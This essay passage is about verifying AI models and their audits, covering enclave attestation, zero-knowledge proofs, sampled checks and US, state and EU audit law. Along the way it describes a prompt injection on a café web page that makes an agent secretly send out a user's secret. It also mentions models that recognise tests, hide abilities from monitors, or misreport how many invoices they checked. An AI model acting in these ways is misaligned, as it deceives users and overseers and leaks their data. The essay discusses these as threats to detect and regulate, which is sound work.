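A start-up attestation covers only what the enclave has loaded by then, and large models normally load from disk afterwards. A provider could therefore truthfully attest to its software and still load the wrong weights. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs open models in enclaves, says it prevents this by dividing the weights into four-kilobyte blocks, hashing each one, and then hashing groups of those hashes together until a single 32-byte hash remains. The start-up attestation covers this final hash and the software that checks every block against it. If someone has altered a block, the enclave rejects it.

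In Tinfoil's tests, the checks made loading a model take about 80 per cent longer, but the model then answered at full speed. Anyone can download an open model, compute the final hash and compare it with the one in the attestation. Users can't see the weights of a private model, but they can confirm that the hash stays the same from day to day. They would still need an auditor to publish the hash of the model it tested, because an unchanged hash doesn't show that anyone audited the model.

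### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which keeps them secret but prevents the developer from later swapping them for others. With each answer, the developer supplies a proof that the committed weights produced it from the user's prompt. If the auditor has signed the commitment, the proof links the answer to the audit. The user has to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but doesn't have to trust a hardware maker.

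Cryptographic proofs can take minutes to produce, longer than most users would wait to confirm that the right model had answered. According to Zhou and colleagues, a system called zkLLM can produce a proof in less than 15 minutes for models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that, for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof, which then took 2.4 seconds to check.

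Newer systems are much faster than zkLLM. *Sable* (November 2026) reports 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token, on a model with 32 billion parameters. At those rates, a proof covering 1,000 tokens would take roughly 15 to 25 seconds, compared with about six and a half minutes for zkLLM on its smaller model. Part of the improvement comes from a faster GPU. Sable doesn't yet hide the weights, so the developer of a closed model couldn't use it without revealing some information about them. FlashProve, another 2026 system in Sable's comparison, does hide them and takes a similar time per active parameter on a much larger model.

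Guo and colleagues also object that zkLLM and similar systems can only prove calculations that give exactly the same result every time, whereas ordinary GPU arithmetic varies slightly from run to run. Providers therefore have to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, which GPUs handle inefficiently. If the auditor tested the model before the conversion, someone also has to show that the conversion did not change its honesty.

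### Checking a random sample of answers

A provider that cheats to save money has to cheat often to save much, so IMMACULATE, a system by Guo and colleagues, doesn't require a proof for every answer. The provider commits to the model and, while answering, to the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and demands proofs only after receiving the answers.

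The provider must then prove how far its scores were from those the committed model would have given at full precision for the same sequence of tokens. Normal rounding errors produce small distances, while a cheaper model or coarser rounding produces larger ones. The provider has to do this for so few answers that the system slows its service by only about 1 per cent.

The number of requests the auditor needs is:

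N = ln(η) / ln(1 − αd)

α is the share of requests on which the provider cheats, d is the chance that the check detects a dishonest answer, and η is the chance of missing the cheating altogether that the auditor is willing to accept. Guo and colleagues take a weak check that detects only 1 per cent of dishonest answers and never accuses an honest provider. If the provider cheats on 10 per cent of requests, about 3,000 audited requests give a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If it cheats on only 1 per cent, the auditor needs about 30,000.

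These guarantees assume that the provider wants to save money and can't recognise the auditor's requests. Guo and colleagues exclude providers willing to use more computing power to serve a different model. The method therefore protects customers well against a reseller cutting its costs, but less well against someone who alters a model to influence its users.

TOPLOC, which Zhou and colleagues also describe, checks a model's internal activity using locality-sensitive hashes. These stay similar when the numbers are similar, whereas the slightest numerical difference between two machines would completely change an ordinary hash. TOPLOC can therefore tolerate normal variation between machines and still detect a change to the model, its precision or the prompt. Detecting prompt changes would help against a reseller that adds a hidden prompt to the genuine model, which fingerprinting with obscure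 facts doesn't catch.

*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a different kind of partial check. The provider commits to all the activity inside the network in under 6 milliseconds, then reveals the values along a path through it. The user can check the result in about 12 milliseconds. But the proof includes some of the model's weights and is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

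### What customers could buy in 2026

Companies use enclaves commercially, mostly to keep customers' data private. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists Tinfoil, NEAR AI Cloud, Venice and several others as offering AI models in enclaves. It describes Microsoft Azure's service as a preview and Anthropic's as a design paper. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) reports that Apple, Google and Meta run some mobile AI features in enclaves or similar environments, though outsiders can inspect some of these systems more fully than others.

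The largest sellers of model access lag behind. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, checked what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documented in May.

| What a customer might want | Availability in 2026 |
|---|---|
| An open model in an enclave, with an attestation the customer can check | On sale from Tinfoil, Cohere and others |
| An attestation through the main model APIs of the four large sellers | None of the four offered one in May |
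| A zero-knowledge proof with each answer | None of the four offered one in May |
| A cryptographically signed evaluation result | Ansari found none at the sellers that provide evaluation reports |

Because the hardware already exists, Ansari attributes the lack of attestations to the companies' product decisions, and thinks they could comply within two or three years if the law required attestations. Ansari estimates that zero-knowledge proofs are about five to ten years away, which may be too pessimistic given the speeds that Sable and FlashProve have reached. Shiina and colleagues say that OpenAI and Anthropic are both working on running models in enclaves.

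Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells one of the more fully documented services. Its *Remote Attestation* explains that every answer comes with a certificate that the customer's software can check. The hardware measures the firmware, the operating system's core, the software that runs the model, and the rules for which programs may run. The list doesn't mention the model's weights, so a customer who wants to know which model answered has to find out whether the certificate covers them. Cohere's *Supported Models* lists open models including Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen, for which customers could at least obtain the original weights for comparison.

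Cohere's app also displays a green shield beside a model that has passed its checks. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns customers not to treat the shield as proof, because nothing links it to the customer's own session. Software on the customer's side provides the protection by blocking the connection if a check fails. The bookkeeper is taking Cohere's word if she relies on the shield, but if her firm runs the checking software, she is relying on her own colleagues and the hardware makers.

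### A valid proof of a misleading audit

An audit can mislead even when its cryptography works. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that saves money by denying claims. An auditor wants proof that the insurer's model decides claims accurately, but the insurer learns the test cases before it commits to a model.

The insurer builds a training set from the test cases, each with its correct answer, and surrounds each one with almost identical cases labelled "deny". It then trains a decision tree, a model that answers through a series of simple questions, in the normal way. The tree gets all the test cases right and denies nearly everything else. In one of the researchers' attacks, the model was more than 99 per cent accurate on the audit's cases but less than 30 per cent on new cases from the same population.

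Every proof in this example is valid. The insurer did train the committed model on the committed data, and the model gave the right answers. The auditor can't reliably expose the trick by testing whether the training data resembles the audit data, because the insurer can add copies of the test cases to the training data until the two match closely enough. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found three vulnerable to attacks of this kind. Three more would be vulnerable if auditors used public test data, as the papers describing those schemes suggest.

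Their remedy is to make the test data independent of both the model and its training data, and to keep drawing new cases. The developer must commit to a model before learning the questions. Attestable Audits can meet this condition because it keeps the auditor's questions encrypted, although its prototype used public benchmarks. If the developer of the bookkeeper's model had known the invoice tasks in advance, it could have trained the model to report truthfully only on those tasks, and the public log would have shown a genuine perfect score.

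Even this remedy guarantees good behaviour only on new cases of the same kind as the test cases. A model that recognises staged tasks, even new ones, may still behave differently in ordinary use.

### What still rests on someone's word

Users of an enclave have to trust the company that made the hardware. For Cohere's service, that means AMD or Intel for the main processor and Nvidia for the GPU. Intel offers an extra check on its attestation service, but the evidence comes from other Intel enclaves. This is like Hardwig's layman asking a second expert about the first, except that both experts work for the same company. Cohere's *Security Model* also appears to leave out attacks that require deep physical access to the hardware, such as probing the chip.

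Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers so that users can choose which one to trust. But a flaw in any one of the enclaves could leak the weights or the questions. A chip maker usually gains less from a good honesty score than the model's developer does, so relying on the chip maker's word is still better than relying on the developer's, provided they aren't the same company.

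An attestation identifies a program, so users also need to inspect that program or trust someone who has. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, demonstrated this with a simulation of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a system of attested servers. They wrote two photo-processing programs and put both on the approved list. Both passed the same checks and returned identical pictures for all 27 test photographs, but one secretly kept enough data to reconstruct a small version of each photograph. Husain and Nguyen don't suggest that Apple does this.

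The system prompt, filters and any steering of the model's output matter for the same reason. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves how much a provider can change without touching the weights. Suppose the model gives each possible next word w a probability P(w), and the provider would prefer Q(w). The provider can get exactly the probabilities it wants by adjusting the model's score z(w) for each word:

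z′(w) = z(w) + ln(Q(w) / P(w))

This works as long as the model already gives some probability to the words the provider wants. For example, suppose the model is about to report whether it opened "some" or "all" of the invoices, and gives "some" a probability of 0.9 and "all" 0.1. Adding 2.2 to the score for "all" and subtracting 2.2 from the score for "some" reverses the two probabilities. The model's hash stays the same, and an attestation that covers only the weights remains true.

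An enclave can rule this out if its attestation also covers the system prompt, the filters and the software that chooses the words. A zero-knowledge proof can too, if the statement it proves includes them. But any change to a prompt or filter breaks the exact match with what the auditor tested, and a hash can't show whether the change affects honesty.

The quality of the audit is the main thing that readers must still take on trust. The table continues the bookkeeper's example, with a prior belief of 0.5, a favourable report, and the assumption that every proof is perfect and covers everything that affects the answer.

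| What the bookkeeper knows | Miss rate | Belief that the answering model is honest |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar reseller claims to serve the audited model | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| A proof shows that the audited model answered | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| A proof also shows that the model really passed the audit | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Both proofs, but the auditor could only converse with the model, as in AuditBench | 0.645 | 0.60 |

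The first row assumes a 0.75 probability that the model is the one that was audited, and the first two rows assume a reporting bias of 0.2. Proof of the model's identity removes the first uncertainty and proof of the score removes the second, but neither changes the audit's miss rate. At the miss rate from AuditBench, the bookkeeper is less confident with perfect proofs than she would be with a better audit and a reseller's unsupported word.

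Enclaves could help her more directly by recording what a model does. Shiina and colleagues built a system that logs the exact contents of any user data before it leaves the enclave, along with the recipient and the reason for sending it. In their demonstration, a user asked an AI agent for a café's opening hours, and a malicious instruction on the café's web page made the agent send the user's secret to an outside address. The agent's answer gave only the opening hours, but the log recorded what it had sent. Logging added about 0.5 per cent to the time agents took on a set of standard tasks.

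The system records only outgoing data, but a model can't open an invoice on another server without sending a request for it. If the bookkeeper's assistant claimed to have checked all forty invoices, she could see from a similar log that it had made only twenty-five requests.

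## Laws that would penalise false assurances and require audits

Even with perfect cryptography, users have to rely on what others tell them for much of what they believe about a model's honesty. The law can make these assurances more reliable by punishing false ones. A company that cares only about money will lie if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the penalty is $1 million and the chance of being caught is one in five (an invented figure), the company will tell any lie worth more than $200,000.

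Effective penalties would reduce reporting bias. In the bookkeeper's example, halving the bias from 0.2 to 0.1 would mean that a favourable report raised her belief in the model's honesty to 0.72 instead of 0.69. Even a penalty that stopped all lying couldn't raise it above 0.76, the limit set by the test.

### What California bans

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, bans some false assurances. According to the act's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), companies that train frontier models "shall not make a materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks those models pose or how the companies manage them. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and may not make false or misleading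 statements about whether they follow it.

The word "misleading" matters because a company can give a false impression without saying anything untrue. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research may not count as a statement about catastrophic risk. If it does, it would probably be exempt because it matched the company's private central estimate.

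The ban's subject, catastrophic risk, limits it more than the exemption does. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. A false claim that a model reports truthfully on invoices falls well outside this definition.

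If OpenAI had falsely stated that its monitors reliably catch models hiding dangerous abilities, it would probably have broken the ban, because those monitors are part of how it manages catastrophic risk. The act also requires developers to tell the state within 15 days if a model deceives them to get round their controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It doesn't require them to report a model for deceiving a customer. The state's yearly incident report will contain only anonymised totals, so users won't learn from it which model was involved.

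A false claim about everyday honesty may still be illegal under other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims by businesses. A regulator could disprove a specific claim, such as "misstates its work in fewer than 1 per cent of tasks", much more easily than a vague one, such as "the world's most aligned model". The specific claim therefore exposes the company to more legal risk, which is a reason to give it more credence.

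### Small fines, and employees who can report a lie

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to developers above the $500 million revenue threshold, so smaller ones are subject to the ban but not to the fine. For the smallest company that could be fined, a single maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption while amending the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The fine alone would hardly deter a leading developer, but a lawsuit that brought internal test results into court could cost it far more in lost customers.

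The act's protection for whistleblowers may deter false statements more than the fine does, because it raises the chance of being caught. A developer must not punish or gag a covered employee who reports a violation, including a false statement, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, provided the employee has reasonable cause to believe the report. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

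The act's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They probably don't cover someone who tests whether a model misreports invoices, though California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. The act doesn't protect reports made to journalists or the public, so a user would normally hear about a lie only if the attorney general acted on a report.

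A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, includes the objection that the act's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to avoid discussing the subject at all. The act partly prevents this by requiring large developers, when they release a new frontier model, to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. But it doesn't require them to publish anything about everyday honesty. If legislators extended the ban to honesty claims without also requiring developers to publish their honesty tests, the safest response for developers would be to leave those results out of the system card.

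### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same ban on false statements, exemption and definition of catastrophic risk as California's act, so it doesn't cover false claims about an AI's everyday honesty either.

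New York's RAISE Act sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut these from $10 million and $30 million. Private citizens can't sue under the act, and it has no section on whistleblowers. It does create an office within the state's financial regulator that can make further rules. Large developers pay for the office and have to report serious incidents to it within 72 hours.

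Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent rule. From January 2028, every developer with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor each year. Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* engrossed before final passage, the auditor could see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer could require the auditor to read them on the premises without taking notes. The audit report would have to describe the auditor's methods, list its staff and their conflicts of interest, and be signed by the lead auditor.

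Because the bill bans false statements in the same section as the rules that the auditor checks, the auditor would have to consider whether the developer had misled the public about catastrophic risk. This makes such a lie more likely to be discovered than in California. However, the developer would choose and pay the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did, and could redact the published report. The bill disqualifies an auditor if either company has a financial interest in the other, but it doesn't mention interests held by competitors. If Anthropic still owns a stake in Goodfire, the bill would bar Goodfire from auditing Anthropic but not OpenAI.

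### What the European Union can demand

European rules focus more on what companies tell the regulator than on what they tell the public. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, though the article does not mention weights by name. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for refusing access, or for answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined €300 million, which would exceed the gain from many more lies than California's $1 million would. The act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

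Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. Because so few evaluators are available, a company might easily use the second exception.

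The code requires signatories to assess four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation can involve deception, but the code is concerned with deception aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so a false report to a bookkeeper would be too minor to count. But if the Commission asked a developer for its honesty tests while investigating one of the four risks, it could fine the developer for a misleading answer.

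| Law | False statements it penalises | Maximum fine | Would it cover a false public claim about everyday honesty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public or private, about catastrophic risk or the company's own framework | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The same | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
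| EU, AI Act | Answers to the Commission's requests for information | 3% of turnover or €15 million | No, but it could cover a false answer about honesty tests |

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the set of proposals from January 2026, would have auditors cover more than these laws do. Besides misuse and security, they would examine unintended behaviour that harms the user, such as giving false medical information or writing faulty code. This would include an assistant lying about unopened invoices. The paper grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), from time-limited audits of a single system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception.

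| Level | Feasible now? | What it adds to a reader's grounds for belief |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Yes. It matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it for frontier AI in general | An outsider has examined a particular system, but relied heavily on information from the developer |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | The auditor has seen more confidential material and looked at the whole company, so the developer can less easily hide a bad result |
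| AAL-3 | Not yet | The auditor has taken still less on trust and examined more of the company's systems and procedures |
| AAL-4 | Not yet | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the developer |

The levels mainly measure how well an audit would withstand deception by the company, not by the model. An AAL-4 auditor could establish that the developer had hidden nothing, yet both could still be fooled by a model that recognised every test. Higher levels therefore mainly reduce reporting bias, and they reduce the miss rate only as far as the extra access leads to better tests.

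The paper also recommends that findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. An honesty result for Claude Code could then have expired the day Anthropic limited the length of its answers, even if no one had noticed a difference. Continuous monitoring of this kind would help with the same-model probability.

The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect more work if audits became compulsory, so there is reason to look for independent support for the claim that the world needs more audits. There is less reason to doubt the paper's statement that nobody can yet carry out its two highest levels, because that statement goes against those organisations' interests.

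### Two federal bills

Two proposals for a national audit requirement were circulating in Washington in autumn 2026. One was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with colleagues from both parties on 23 July. The House referred it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the bill's independent audits. The other was a confidential draft by Anthropic, which Politico published on 16 October.

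According to PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary by a service that tracks legislation, the bill would require large developers to have an independent audit every year. Those with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to use a licensed verifier at least every six months. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show technical skill and independence from the AI industry. The government could revoke the licence if the verifier lost that independence or materially misrepresented something.

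Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would need only to register with the Commerce Department. They could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

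| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the largest developers | Verifiers with a licence that the government can revoke | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| What happens after an alarming finding | The Commerce Secretary can suspend the model, at first for about 45 days | The department has to persuade a federal court, which gives no deference to the evaluator |
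| State laws on frontier AI | Largely overridden | Largely overridden, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

The difference in the middle row affects how much effect an auditor's warning has. In Gujarat, truthful audits reduced pollution mainly at the plants the regulator was likely to punish. If a court has to decide every question afresh, a developer has less to fear from a bad report, and so less reason to fix the fault before the auditor arrives. Hashim does credit Anthropic's draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

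Hashim expects both bills to override the acts in California, New York and Illinois. That could remove those acts' bans on false statements, so a federal law might bring more audits but fewer penalties for false claims about audit results. Anthropic has told lawmakers that it will rewrite its wording on state laws, which it said was "not precise enough". Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other objections.

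### Whether auditors should need a licence

Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Gujarat's audit market worked much like that. A licensed auditor would have something to lose by being lenient, as DeAngelo argues large accounting firms do. Licensing would also keep out firms that a competent person would hire only to get a pass.

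But Gujarat's auditors already needed a certificate, and the threat of losing it did little to stop false reports while factories chose their auditors and nobody routinely repeated the readings. A licensing authority for AI would probably have to rerun a sample of tests to give auditors much reason to fear it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar body, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms.

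The FRONTIER Act weakens another penalty for careless audits. PRIA reports that licensed verifiers would have broad immunity from lawsuits over the harms they assess, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Immunity might persuade cautious firms to enter the market, since one catastrophe could otherwise bankrupt them. But a verifier that negligently missed a fault would risk losing its licence but not having to pay damages, so users would depend even more on the government's willingness to revoke licences.

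Cost is a weaker objection for top-tier companies. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks to answer one broad question. Answering ten such questions at each of five companies every six months would occupy about 60 people full time, or 12 per company. Assuming, for illustration, that each person costs $500,000 a year, each company would pay $6 million a year, less than 0.2 per cent of the AI spending that puts it in this tier. Finding the 60 people would be harder, since METR has about 35 employees. Strict licensing could make the shortage worse. The bill would have a congressional watchdog monitor whether there are enough verifiers.

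Licensing could also make capture worse if the industry dominated the body that grants licences, or if a few approved firms became too close to their few clients. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a waiting period for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. Even with both measures, auditors would still want developers to hire them again. A licensing authority could remove that incentive by assigning auditors itself, since it would already have a list of qualified ones.

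The best argument for Anthropic's lighter approach is that nobody yet knows what a good audit of an AI company looks like. Cotra thinks it is too early to speak of auditing while methods are unsettled. A licence based on the methods of 2026 might tie everyone to tests that models soon learn to recognise. But the government could require independence, disclosure and repeatable results without prescribing particular tests. Banning the Commerce Department from ever setting standards seems a poor response to uncertainty, because the department could not then act on what auditors learn. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, told Hashim that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create federal rules "that can evolve in time".

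Audits under the Illinois act already risk becoming box-ticking. The auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed its own framework, and California, New York and Illinois all penalise companies for breaking theirs, so a company can reduce its risk of both a bad audit and a penalty by promising less. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let auditors choose their own measures and change the scope of an audit if they find something unexpected, which would make it harder for a company to pass by writing an easy framework. Without that freedom, an auditor in Illinois could truthfully report full compliance at a company whose model regularly lies to customers, because the framework only has to cover catastrophes.
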